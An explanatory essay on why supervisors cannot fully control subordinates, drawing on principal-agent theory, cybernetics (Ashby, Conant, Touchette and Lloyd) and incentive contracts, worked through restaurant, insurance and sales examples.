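# Why supervisors cannot fully control subordinates: information limits in principal-agent relationships

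## What would full control of a subordinate be, and why is it said to be impossible?

In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, and wants the agent to carry it out in the principal's interest. Examples include employers and employees, shareholders and managers, clients and lawyers, and voters and legislators. Economists developed a theory of these relationships in the 1970s from earlier work on how people share risk, and political scientists, accountants and students of organisations soon adopted it. As early as 1776, Adam Smith reported that French landowners complained about tenants who farmed for a share of the crop. The tenants took every chance to use the landlord's cattle for haulage instead of ploughing, because they kept all the profit from haulage but only a share of the harvest. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in their textbook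 *The Theory of Incentives I*, treat this misuse of the cattle as a typical case of conduct that the principal cannot see.

Some argue that no principal ever controls an agent completely, because full control would require the principal to gather and process everything relevant that the agent knows and does, and nobody can do that with an acceptable amount of time and money. A landlord, for example, would have to know where every ox was at every hour.

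### The terms

CORE Econ's *Getting the work done*, part of an economics textbook, uses the example of a restaurant owner who wants her staff to be pleasant to customers. Suppose she employs one waiter and spends most of the evening in the kitchen. He wants the job, but he would also like an easy night.

A waiter's supervisor cannot see how attentive he is while she stands at the stove. His attentiveness is a *hidden action*, meaning conduct of the agent that the principal cannot observe. (The older name, borrowed from insurance, is moral hazard.) *Hidden information* is what he knows and she does not. For example, he may have overheard that the couple at table four have a train to catch, and he knew when he applied whether he had the patience for the work. When hidden information concerns the agent's own characteristics and predates the contract, economists call the problem adverse selection.

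The owner and the waiter can both see some facts that neither can prove. If the owner watches the waiter scowl at a customer, she knows what happened, but as CORE Econ points out, a court would have great trouble deciding whether she may withhold wages because he smiled too little. Economists call such facts *non-verifiable*. In theory, they do less damage than one might expect, as Laffont and Martimort show for circumstances that both sides come to know. Suppose the owner and waiter will both learn, on the day, whether a private party will be easy or hard to serve, and the hours and pay ought to differ accordingly. They can agree in advance that each will report separately to an arbiter. If the reports match, the terms for that case apply. If they differ, the party is cancelled and the waiter is not paid. Neither gains by lying while the other tells the truth. But on an easy day both might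 report a hard one, because the waiter profits and the owner would rather hold the party on bad terms than lose it. Laffont and Martimort show that better-chosen penalties for mismatched reports remove this outcome. The argument about control therefore depends mainly on what the principal does not know, and much less on what she cannot prove.

*Full control* means that in every situation the agent does what the principal would want if she knew everything relevant. This requires more than obedience. If a restaurant owner has told a waiter to recommend the fish, and he can smell that it has gone bad, he would be obeying her by recommending it, but she would not want him to. Full control also requires more than the right to give orders. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control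 over decisions, which depends on who has the information. The owner has formal authority over the wine list, but if only the waiter knows which bottles guests send back, and she follows his advice, he is more or less choosing the list.

Three further terms describe how far a principal falls short. The *first best* is the outcome she could attain if she could observe and enforce everything at no cost. In Laffont and Martimort's basic model, she would then do as well as if she performed the task herself with the agent's skills. The *second best* is the best outcome attainable given what she cannot observe. *Agency loss* is the difference between the outcome she intended and the one delegation produces. A badly designed contract can make this loss larger than necessary, but even an ideal one achieves only the second best.

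Principals and agents also spend money to keep the loss down. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided the total, which they called agency costs, into three parts:

- *Monitoring costs* are what the principal spends to limit the agent's departures from her interest. Jensen and Meckling used the word broadly, so that it takes in budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as watching.
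- *Bonding costs* are what the agent spends to guarantee that he will not harm the principal, or that she will receive compensation if he does.
- *Residual loss* is the money value of the divergence that remains after both have monitored and bonded as much as is worthwhile.

In a made-up example, the owner pays a floor manager $25 an evening to watch the room. The waiter spends $5 worth of his own time logging his tables so that the owner will trust him with the better section. Service still falls short of what the owner wanted, and she loses $20 in business. The total agency cost is $50. Only the $20 in lost business is agency loss in the sense defined above, since the other $30 went toward keeping that loss from being larger. The owner would do better not to hire a second floor manager for another $25, even if doing so would eliminate the whole $20 loss.

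So a remaining gap does not prove bad management, because the first best is a benchmark that assumes information is free. Jensen and Meckling likewise considered company managers' failure to maximise the value of the firm perfectly consistent with efficiency. They also thought agency costs arise in any cooperative effort between two or more people, including the co-authoring of their own paper.

### The argument in steps

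Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar give a recent version of the argument in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026). They wrote it with AI systems in mind, particularly those in which one program hands out subtasks to others, but its structure is general. The version below is worded to fit any principal and agent.

1. While doing the task, the agent meets relevant information that the principal does not have.
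2. Making the principal fully informed would mean exposing every step the agent takes and having the principal process all of it.
3. That costs too much, or takes up so much of the principal's effort that it defeats the purpose of delegating.
4. So some relevant information and conduct stay unobserved.
5. Where the agent's aims also differ from the principal's, the agent can exploit what stays unobserved.

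Rauba and colleagues state the first two steps as premises and derive the fourth. The third and fifth come from their discussion of costs and conflicting goals.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Laffont and Martimort observe that delegating a task can itself give the agent access to facts the principal lacks. The tenant sees the weather on the land, and the advocate finds out how difficult the case is. Principals also often hire agents for their specialised knowledge. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom they quote, concluded in 1968 that such a principal "can never hope to completely check the agent's performance".

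The second premise involves two separate burdens, exposure to the subordinate's work and processing what is seen, and technology has eased the first far more than the second. If the owner had a camera follow each of five waiters through a six-hour shift, she would have thirty hours of recordings from a single evening and no extra time to watch them. Processing can also require specialist training. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a review for scholars of organisations, describes a research scientist who works on a personal project on company time, which the managers cannot detect because the research is so complex. Even if they stood in the laboratory all day, they would lack the training to interpret what they saw.

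The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is also the premise most open to challenge. Rauba and colleagues argue that monitoring is impractical when it takes longer than the task itself, and that there would be little reason to delegate if observation required no resources. Monitoring does take longer than some tasks, but an owner can count the night's takings in a few minutes, although earning them took the whole evening. The second point seems overstated. Laffont and Martimort list several motives for delegation, including the gains from dividing up work and the principal's lack of time or ability, and some of these would remain even with perfect observation. An owner who could see every table from the kitchen would still need somebody to carry the plates. The premise is strongest where the principal delegates to save her own attention, because watching the agent uses up that attention.

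Step 4 therefore follows for many tasks, but it is a modest conclusion. It concerns only *some* relevant information, which might be a great deal or very little. Rauba and colleagues also limit it to what the principal does not observe directly at the time. The owner who missed a rude remark on Friday may read about it in a customer's review on Monday, and if the waiter expects that, he may not make the remark.

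### Two sources of the gap

The fifth step adds a conflict of aims. In the standard theory, incentive problems require both conflicting objectives and dispersed information, which Laffont and Martimort name as their two basic elements. They explain that if the agent wanted something different but had no private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled him perfectly. The waiter might want to sit down at nine o'clock, but an owner who saw everything, with a court that enforced her contract, could make his pay depend on his staying on his feet. Eisenhardt writes that when there is no conflict of goals, the agent will behave as the principal would like, whether or not anyone monitors him. Rauba and colleagues likewise hold that an imbalance of information is harmless as long as agents report truthfully and their incentives fully align with the principal's.

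Even a subordinate who wants only what the supervisor wants can fail to deliver it, because he may lack information or misunderstand an instruction. Suppose a restaurant owner has promised the window table to a regular and forgotten to tell her waiter. However devoted he is, he will give it to the first couple who come in. Or suppose she tells him to "look after table nine" because the guests are celebrating, and he thinks she means that they are trouble.

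Garicano and Rayo (2015) base their survey, *Why organizations fail*, on this distinction. They argue that people fail to act together because they do not want to or because they do not know how to. The second kind of failure occurs because people have limited time and limited powers of thought, so even willing agents cannot solve every problem or make themselves precisely understood. One example of the first kind is the cover-up of a large trading scandal in London, in which subordinates kept bad news from their superiors. Examples of the second are mergers in which the two workforces brought incompatible languages to the same job. An older branch of economics, the theory of teams that Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in 1972, dealt only with the second kind. Team members all share one objective, but coordinating them is still a problem because each knows something different.

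The distinction matters for the remedy. Bonuses and inspections work on the waiter's motives, so they do not help if he was never told about the window table. The argument in five steps is about what the agent knows and the principal does not, but here the owner had the missing fact. Watching the waiter's every movement would not have fixed the problem, because she needed to tell him about the table. Even a fully informed principal would still have to communicate her wishes. In practice the two sources are hard to tell apart, especially because an agent who did not want to do something can usually say that he did not know.

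### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that supervisors cannot fully control subordinates can mean two things, both examined in the sections below. The *strong claim* is that full control requires full information, so any relevant ignorance on the principal's part reduces control. The *weak claim* is that, under ordinary conditions, what the agent does differs at least somewhat from what the principal intended.

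The five steps do not establish the strong claim. They lead only to the conclusion that some conduct goes unobserved. To conclude that this conduct is also uncontrolled, one must assume that a principal can control only what she observes. That assumption is open to doubt, because a loyal agent who understands the task well may do exactly what the principal would want even when unobserved. Laffont and Martimort mention another exception: if luck played no part in results, the principal could infer the agent's effort from the output, and she would lose nothing by being unable to see it. Because the strong claim is universal, one sound exception is enough to refute it.

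Jensen and Meckling made a version of the weak claim when they wrote that it is "generally impossible" for the principal or the agent to ensure, at zero cost, that the agent makes the best decisions from the principal's point of view. The qualifiers "generally" and "at zero cost" allow for many exceptions. The claim also doesn't specify the size of the gap between the agent's decisions and the best ones, so someone could accept it and still believe that the typical gap is worth a few dollars an evening.

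Political scientists have disagreed about how much control is lost through delegation. *Representation or abdication?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 2000) reports that many scholars think conflicting interests and missing information turn delegation into abdication, a conclusion Lupia and McCubbins reject. Abdication is a much stronger claim than incomplete control, and the evidence for it can be ambiguous. *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) starts from the observation that legislatures around the world delegate some policy making to experts and then accept the experts' proposals without question or amendment. Many scholars took this as a sign that elected representatives had lost control of government because of complexity. But the same pattern would appear if the experts had drafted every clause with the legislature's wishes in mind.

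## How much would a supervisor have to know?

According to the five-step argument, a fully informed principal would have to take in more information than she practically can. To judge this claim, we need a rough idea of how much information full control would require. Two well-known ways of measuring it come from physics and from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things.

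### Requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treated regulation as a game. One player, the disturber, picks a row of a table. The regulator sees the row and then picks a column, and the letter where they cross is the outcome. In this table the regulator wants an *a*:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

He can always get one, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If he loses γ, he cannot get one in row 3. Ashby proved a general limit for tables in which no column contains the same letter twice. If there are *r* rows and the regulator has *c* columns to choose from, then at least *r/c* different outcomes will occur once the disturber has tried every row. With nine disturbances and three responses, for example, there will be at least three outcomes. A regulator who wants only one outcome therefore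 needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It is a fact about how letters can be arranged in a table, so no experiment could overturn it.

The condition about columns, that one response never has the same result for two different disturbances, often fails in real work. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler is expecting one of three guests but does not know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Two drinks are enough for the three guests because sherry suits both men, so the butler needs to know only whether the guest is Mrs. B. Likewise, a supervisor needs to know only the facts about a case that change what ought to be done, which may be far fewer than all the facts.

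*The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn on the Principia Cybernetica Web, rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in quite complex surroundings, though it can only speed up or slow down its random movements.

Where the condition does hold, the regulator also has to find out which disturbance has occurred. Ashby concluded that nobody's capacity as a regulator can exceed their capacity as a channel of communication. His example is a general facing ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) The general gets his intelligence from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours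 a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million he would need. Better intelligence would not be enough, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits a day.

### One bit of control for one bit of information

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a related limit that also covers partial control. They measured uncertainty by its *entropy*. For equally likely possibilities, this is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single one out, so two possibilities have an entropy of one bit and eight have three. (In general it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the possibilities, where *p* is the probability of each.) *Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in this case how much the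 controller has found out about the system. The theorem is:

entropy removed ≤ the most that could be removed without looking + mutual information gathered

So each bit the controller gathers can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Touchette and Lloyd's example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or reverse it. An equivalent case is a lamp in a locked room, with a button in the corridor that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and somebody in the corridor wants it off. Without looking, she gains nothing by pressing the button, since the lamp will be on half the time whatever she does. If she can look through the keyhole, she gets one bit of information and can make sure the lamp is off, which removes one bit of entropy.

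*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, adds an unreliable sensor. Suppose a colleague reports the state of the lamp and is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who acts on his reports will leave the lamp on 10% of the time, so 0.47 bits of entropy remain. His reports carried 0.53 bits of information, which is exactly the amount of entropy removed and only about half the information needed for full control of the lamp.

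The term for control without looking is the most entropy that any single fixed action could remove, taken over all possible starting situations and not only the actual one. It covers all of them because looking narrows the range of possibilities the controller faces, and a fixed action may work better on that narrower range than on the whole.

### Twenty claims handlers

Suppose an insurance office has twenty claims handlers, who each handle 50 cases a day. Every case is one of eight equally likely kinds, and each kind needs its own response. The handlers use no judgement of their own and rely on the supervisor's instructions. Identifying the kind of each case takes three bits, so the supervisor needs 20 × 50 × 3 = 3,000 bits a day to direct every response.

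Suppose the supervisor can absorb only 1,000 bits a day. If she spreads them evenly, she gets the answer to one yes-or-no question about each case. That narrows eight kinds to four, so a guess among them is right 25% of the time. If she instead studies a third of the cases fully and guesses the rest, she directs all of that third and an eighth of the rest correctly, or about 42% of all cases.

Concentration wins because the bits spent on a case become more valuable as they add up. The first bit raises the chance of a correct response from an eighth to a quarter, the second to a half, and the third to certainty. A supervisor who glances at everything keeps buying the first bit, which is worth least. (The theorem would allow more than 42%. By a standard result in information theory, 1,000 bits could in principle secure about 63%, but only through elaborate codes that describe many cases jointly.)

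The lesson about selective attention depends on the example's assumptions that a wrong response is worth nothing and that every case matters equally. If four of the kinds were emergencies, and any emergency response prevented most of the harm, then asking one question about every case might be the best use of her time. If a third of the claims accounted for 80% of the money, the argument for concentration would be stronger, because she would direct more than 82% of the money correctly by studying those claims and guessing the rest. How much she should inspect at all is a separate question, which depends on the resources inspection takes.

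### Control without looking

Engineers use the term *open-loop* for control without looking. Touchette and Lloyd give a throttle and a hand brake as examples, because both act the same way whatever the state of the machine. If the person in the corridor could cut the power to the locked room, she could be sure the lamp was off without knowing whether it had been on.

Organisations use a lot of open-loop control. A locked stockroom prevents theft whether or not anyone is planning to steal. Standard procedures work similarly when some kinds of case are common. Suppose that 65% of the claims in the insurance office were of one kind and each of the other seven kinds made up 5%. A standing order to treat every claim as the common kind would be right 65% of the time and take up none of the supervisor's attention during the day. That is higher than the 42% she achieved by hard study when all the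 kinds were equally likely.

But the order also makes a handler give the wrong response to the other 35%, even when he can see that it is wrong. The lock on the stockroom stops the night clerk who has run out of forms as well as the thief. Measures like these remove good variety along with bad. An office that refused every claim would be perfectly predictable, with an entropy of zero, but an insurer would not want it. Touchette and Lloyd note that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy.

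Their theorem also does not account for incentives. A claims handler, unlike a lamp, might behave differently when no one is watching. Even a supervisor with all 3,000 bits could give the right instruction to someone who ignores it. Entropy also does not measure importance. The choice between two polite greetings can carry one bit of uncertainty, the same as the choice between approving and refusing a million-dollar claim.

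Applying the theorem to organisations is therefore an analogy, and anyone who uses it has to specify the states, the responses and what the subordinates contribute. The figure of 3,000 bits depends on choosing eight kinds of case, and with 64 kinds it would be 6,000. The most doubtful assumption is that the handlers contribute nothing. If each handler recognised the kind of case in front of him and wanted to treat it properly, the supervisor would not need to learn its kind.

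Ashby saw this way around his own law and called it amplification. If a water bath's temperature needs correcting up or down 100 times a day, keeping it steady takes 36,500 one-bit corrections a year. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection and design, its maker gets all those corrections for about a thirty-sixth of the effort. Similarly, twenty men who could never adjust the temperature and humidity of two thousand rooms by hand might be able to maintain two thousand air conditioners. The law still holds, because the information the men lack goes directly from each room to its air conditioner.

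A supervisor who selects and trains good subordinates does much the same. This is a reason to doubt Ashby's remark that, by the law of requisite variety, Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". Ashby himself added that the future would have to test whether this was true. It would be true of a dictator who decided every case himself, but one who picked and trained thousands of officials was regulating in stages.

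### Knowledge that is costly to move

If information can go straight to the subordinates, the supervisor can choose where it is used. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) describe two ways to bring knowledge and the right to decide together. An organisation can move the knowledge to the people who have the right to decide, or give that right to the people who have the knowledge. How hard it is to move knowledge depends on its kind. They call knowledge *general* if it is easy to pass on, as prices and quantities are, and *specific* if it is hard to pass on.

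The starting point is the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 article *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argues against central planning. Hayek held that no single mind ever has all the knowledge an economy runs on, since it consists largely of facts about particular times and places, such as a half-empty freighter, an underused machine or one person's unusual skill. These facts lose their use when they are turned into statistics. A planner who knows the total empty space in the country's steamers still does not know which one could take a load of timber on Thursday. Hayek concluded that decisions must be left to the people who know the circumstances, because they could not first communicate everything they know to a central board.

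Jensen and Meckling point out that Hayek took the distribution of knowledge as given and never discussed the cost of transferring it. They think that people can pass on even knowledge of particular circumstances, and that the question is whether doing so is worth the cost. That cost is higher than it looks, because transferring knowledge means getting the other person to understand it well enough to act on it, which buying a physics book doesn't achieve. After a mistake, it is often obvious that one easily sent fact would have prevented it, but somebody would have had to know in advance that this fact would matter. Otherwise they would have had to send it along with many others, most of which nobody would ever use, so the relevant cost is that of sending them all.

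Supervisors are also limited in how much information they can take in. Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, argued in the 1950s that people have *bounded rationality*, meaning they can store, process and communicate only so much. John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom applied this idea to hierarchies in 1991. The managers in their model all want what is best for the firm, but each has limited time to learn about the units below. A firm can therefore benefit from having several managers, even though none of them needs watching, because together they can learn more than one could.

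Letting the subordinate decide saves the cost of informing the owner, but it brings back the conflict between their aims. In a made-up example, a decision is worth $100 if made with full local knowledge and in the owner's interest, but only $70 if the owner makes it without that knowledge. Informing her costs $40, which leaves $60. A subordinate who knows the facts but leans somewhat towards his own convenience would produce $85. The owner should let him decide, even though she gets $15 less than the ideal.

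These costs change with technology. Jensen and Meckling mention that United and American Airlines gained a major advantage from computer systems that made it cheaper to pass on prices, schedules and the number of empty seats. A computer can easily record and add up such items, but a crew member's sense that a particular passenger is about to cause trouble is harder to record.

### The planning model at Ahlstrom

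Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, saw an attempt to pass knowledge up to top management fail in his first job. His prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), describes how Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, hired him to put a company-wide planning model into use. The model was a linear program, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, and it had thousands of variables and hundreds of constraints. It described every factory's production, investment plans and links with the others. Top management hoped it would help with long-term strategy.

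Holmström's most urgent task was collecting the data. The factory staff were deeply suspicious of a 23-year-old mathematician from headquarters whose model would inform decisions about which factories received investment money. They wanted to know which numbers to feed into it so that their own factory would get its share, and he grew increasingly worried that they would game the model. He also concluded that reasonable data would have been very hard to obtain "even assuming the best of intentions at the factory level". The quality of the figures varied a lot, and people often disagreed about them, especially where one factory's work depended on another's.

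After some months he proposed giving up the grand model and building small ones for individual factories, which had some success. He ran a factory's data through a small program, told the staff what it recommended and why, and learned from the discussion what he had left out. With this method there is less need to foresee which facts will matter, because a bad recommendation reveals the relevant missing fact and nobody has to send all the others. His other proposal, to allocate investment funds through a kind of internal market, failed.

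The case is one participant's recollection from decades later, and it can't show how well the big model would have planned with good data. It is useful because it includes both sources of the gap. If the factories had been honest, there would have been no gaming, but headquarters would still have had poor figures.

### Why instructions stay incomplete

A supervisor who can't follow each case might try to write down in advance what to do in every situation. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features of an insurance claim could matter, such as whether the customer has claimed before and whether there is a police report. Those features can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. If each combination could require any of eight responses, and the responses followed no pattern, a complete rulebook would contain more than three million bits. The supervisor who handles 1,000 bits a day would need over eight years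 to write it, and one more feature would double the work.

This figure is an extreme, because real work usually has patterns. If only three of the features matter, eight lines are enough. Ashby thought that most of the world is "reducible" in this way. Turning the page of a book, for example, does not change the lights or move the table. He believed that regulation would be impossible if everything affected everything else.

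But to write the eight lines, the supervisor has to know in advance which three features matter, which is Jensen and Meckling's problem of foresight again. The restaurant owner who told her waiter to recommend the fish did not add "unless it has gone bad", and she could not have listed every other exception. Trying to do so would also be wasteful. The insurance office handles about 250,000 claims in a working year, so at least three-quarters of the million situations would not come up that year. Economists call a contract with gaps like these *incomplete*. A sensible supervisor leaves many of the gaps open and relies on somebody to use judgement when an odd case arrives.

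### The good regulator theorem

A complete rulebook would pair every situation with one response. Conant and Ashby proved a theorem about such pairings in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), but writers on control often cite the title as though it were the result. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), for instance, repeats that every effective regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. If that were true in the ordinary sense of "model", a supervisor would need something like a copy of her subordinates' work in her head.

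In the theorem, the states of a system occur with fixed probabilities, and the state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome P and sometimes one that leads to Q. It could lower the entropy by always choosing, in that state, whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall, so it could not have been optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, and it then does exactly one thing in each state.

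Here, "model" means only this pairing of states with actions. A list of rules would qualify, as would a regulator that does the same thing in every state, if that works best. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, but said that those are unnecessarily complex. The proof therefore covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it does not strictly establish the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

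Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that does cover every good regulator. Whenever a system succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. But the beliefs depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system, and they may be trivial.

Neither theorem supports the strong claim that full control requires full information. Conant and Ashby's regulator can respond to every state of the system, so they assume access to the information and do not ask how hard it is to get. Their distinction between regulators that react to errors and regulators that react to the causes of errors is more useful to supervisors. A cow's brain triggers heat production when its blood cools, but its skin also senses cold air, so its body can start warming before the blood temperature drops. Conant and Ashby argue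 that a regulator that reacts to errors can only succeed partially, because it detects a disturbance through the error it is supposed to prevent. A supervisor who finds out about problems only from customers' complaints is in the same position.

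## Why can results not replace watching the work?

A supervisor who cannot watch the work may still see its results. The restaurant owner does not know how her waiter treats the guests, but she can count the takings at closing time. If she paid him a share of them, he would have a reason to be attentive even when she was not looking. Commissions, piece rates and bonuses use the same idea. Economists use the *hidden-action model* to work out how far such pay can replace observation, and what it costs.

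### The model

In the model, the result depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on luck. The principal offers a contract that sets the pay for each possible result. If the agent accepts, he decides how hard to work, luck does the rest, and she pays him according to the result. She never sees the effort itself. In his prize lecture, Holmström describes her problem as choosing the pay scheme and the level of effort that leave her the most after wages, subject to two conditions:

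- The *participation constraint*: the agent expects to do at least as well under the contract as he could elsewhere.
- The *incentive constraint*: the effort the principal wants is also the effort the agent prefers, given the pay scheme.

The principal in this model lacks only the ability to watch the agent work. She knows how much he dislikes effort and how effort changes the odds of each outcome, so she can predict what he will do under any contract.

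Many versions of the principal-agent model add *limited liability*, a floor on the agent's pay. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) set the floor at zero, so the agent never has to pay the principal. They note that this rules out trivial but unrealistic solutions.

### A bonus that costs more than it earns

Suppose a company is considering hiring the restaurant's private room, and the booking would be worth $100 to the owner. She asks the waiter to win it. If he only answers the company's questions, the chance of a booking is 50%. If he draws up a menu, shows the organisers around and follows up with a call, the chance rises to 80%. He would do this extra work for $12. He does not mind risk, and his pay for the task cannot go below zero.

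The effort is worth making because it raises the average value of the attempt from $50 to $80 and costs $12, leaving a surplus of $18. An owner who could see whether he made the effort would pay him $12 only if he did, and would keep $68 on average.

But this owner sees only whether the booking comes in. If she pays a flat $12, he can take the money and do nothing extra. So she offers a bonus, *b*, for a booking. He expects 0.8*b* − 12 if he makes the effort and 0.5*b* if he does not. The incentive constraint is therefore:

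0.8*b* − 12 ≥ 0.5*b*, which means *b* ≥ 40

A bonus of $40 that he earns 80% of the time costs her $32 on average and leaves her $48. If she offers no bonus, he makes no effort and she keeps the whole $50. She does better without the bonus, so the $18 is lost.

The bonus costs so much because he would earn it half the time without trying. On average he gets $32 for work that costs him $12, and economists call the extra $20 a *rent*. Getting him to work would create $18, but she would give away $20 in rent. If there were no floor on his pay, she could avoid the rent by paying him $20 for a booking and fining him $20 for a failure. The $40 gap would still motivate him, but his average pay would be only $12. Employers can rarely impose such fines, because workers may not have the money and the law may forbid it.

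The owner knows exactly what the waiter will do, so she is neither mistaken nor deceived. Effort creates a surplus whenever a booking is worth more than $40, but she will pay for it only when a booking is worth more than about $107. Between those figures, she accepts slack that she would not accept if she could see him work.

Sappington, in *Limited Liability Contracts*, found something similar in a richer model, where the agent learns how favourable conditions are before he decides how much to produce. When the law or the contract caps penalties, the principal asks for less than the efficient output, except in the best conditions and perhaps in some very bad ones. In his example, the efficient output in poor conditions is half a unit, but the principal asks for only two-sevenths. If she asked for more in poor conditions, she would have to pay the agent more in good ones to stop him from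 pretending that conditions were poor.

### Results as evidence

A booking is only weak evidence that the waiter made an effort. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence by dividing the probability of a result if the agent works by its probability if he slacks. The ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, for a booking and 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, for a failure. A result is evidence of effort if its ratio is above one and of slacking if it is below one.

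When the agent has only two courses of action, does not mind risk and cannot earn less than zero, the best contract pays him for just one outcome, the one with the highest likelihood ratio, as Dütting and colleagues explain. If *L* is that ratio, a little algebra gives the average pay needed to induce effort:

average pay = cost of effort ÷ (1 − 1/*L*)

With a cost of $12 and a ratio of 1.6, the pay is $32, as in the example. With a ratio of 3, it would be $18. As the ratio grows, the pay approaches $12, which is what an owner who could see everything would pay. As the ratio falls towards one, the pay rises without limit, because effort then has almost no effect on the result.

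Watching helps because it provides stronger evidence. Suppose the owner can have a floor manager keep an eye on the waiter. If he slacks, the floor manager catches him half the time, whether or not the booking comes in, and never accuses him falsely. The owner now pays the bonus only if the company books and there is no report of slack. A waiter who slacks will collect it only 25% of the time, so the incentive constraint becomes:

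0.8*b* − 12 ≥ 0.25*b*, which means *b* ≥ 21.8

The likelihood ratio has doubled to 3.2. The bonus costs the owner about $17.50 on average and leaves her about $62.50, so she now gains by asking for effort. She had $50 before, so the monitoring is worth at most $12.50 to her. The waiter gets the remaining $5.50 of the $18 surplus. If monitoring cost $15, she would refuse to pay for it, even though it would create $18 in surplus.

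The waiter in this example works because the floor manager might catch him slacking, so there is never anything to report. An accountant who looked at the record of reports would conclude that the monitoring had achieved nothing.

### The price of risk

The waiter did not mind risk, but most people do when a large part of their income is at stake. If pay depends on results, it also depends on luck, and someone who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. In his lecture, Holmström gives the condition for the best contract when the agent can either work or slack and the principal wants him to work. For every result *x*:

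1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = *λ* + *μ*[1 − *f*<sub>L</sub>(*x*)/*f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)]

Here *s*(*x*) is the pay for result *x*, and *u*′ is the satisfaction the agent would get from one more dollar. That satisfaction shrinks as he gets richer, so the left-hand side rises with his pay. The terms *f*<sub>H</sub> and *f*<sub>L</sub> are the probabilities of the result under high and low effort, so the fraction in the brackets is one divided by the likelihood ratio. The numbers *λ* and *μ* are positive. The size of *λ* depends on how hard it is to satisfy the participation constraint, and the size of *μ* depends on how hard it is to satisfy the incentive constraint.

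If *μ* were zero, the right-hand side would be the same for every result, and the agent would get a fixed wage that protected him from all risk. Because *μ* is positive, he gets more than that wage when the result is evidence of effort and less when it is evidence of slack. The difference grows with the strength of the evidence. Holmström found this surprising because the principal already knows that the agent worked, since she designed the contract so that he would.

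Pay under the best contract therefore depends on what a result reveals about effort, which need not match what the result is worth. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, has an example with three levels of output:

| | Low output | Middling output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with high effort | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability with low effort | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
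| Likelihood ratio | 0.8 | 0.25 | 5 |

The best contract pays least for middling output, which is four times as likely when the agent slacks as when he works and is therefore the strongest evidence of low effort. It pays more for low output, which is nearly as likely when he works as when he slacks. Such contracts are rare in practice, perhaps because an agent with a middling result could earn more by destroying some of his output.

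A numerical example shows what the risk costs. Suppose a salesman's satisfaction with his pay is its square root, and he could earn a safe $100 elsewhere, which gives him 10 units of satisfaction. Working hard lowers his satisfaction by 3 units and raises his chance of making a sale from 50% to 80%. If his employer could see him work, she would pay him a fixed $169, which gives him 13 units, or 10 after subtracting the 3 for hard work. Since she can't, his pay has to depend on the sale. Raising his chance of a sale by 30 percentage points must be worth 3 units to him, so the pay for a sale must give him 10 more units than the pay for no sale. The cheapest contract that does this and still matches his outside option pays $225 for a sale, which gives him 15 units, and $25 otherwise, which gives him 5.

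His average pay is now $185. The extra $16 only compensates him for the risk, so it makes him no better off. Nobody gains from it, whereas the waiter's rent would have benefited the waiter.

Stole points out that the contract also works only if the employer can commit herself not to renegotiate it. Once the salesman has done his work, but before either of them knows the result, she could replace the risky contract with a fixed $169. He would be just as happy, and she would save $16 on average. But if he expected her to make that offer, he would have no reason to work.

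Simple commissions involve the same trade-off. They have the advantage that they are hard to game. A salesman who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target may hold back orders near the end of the month, either because he has already reached the target or because he no longer can. With a commission, the next sale always earns him the same. In Holmström's version of this model, the best share of each extra dollar to give the agent is:

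*α* = 1/(1 + *rσ*²*c*″)

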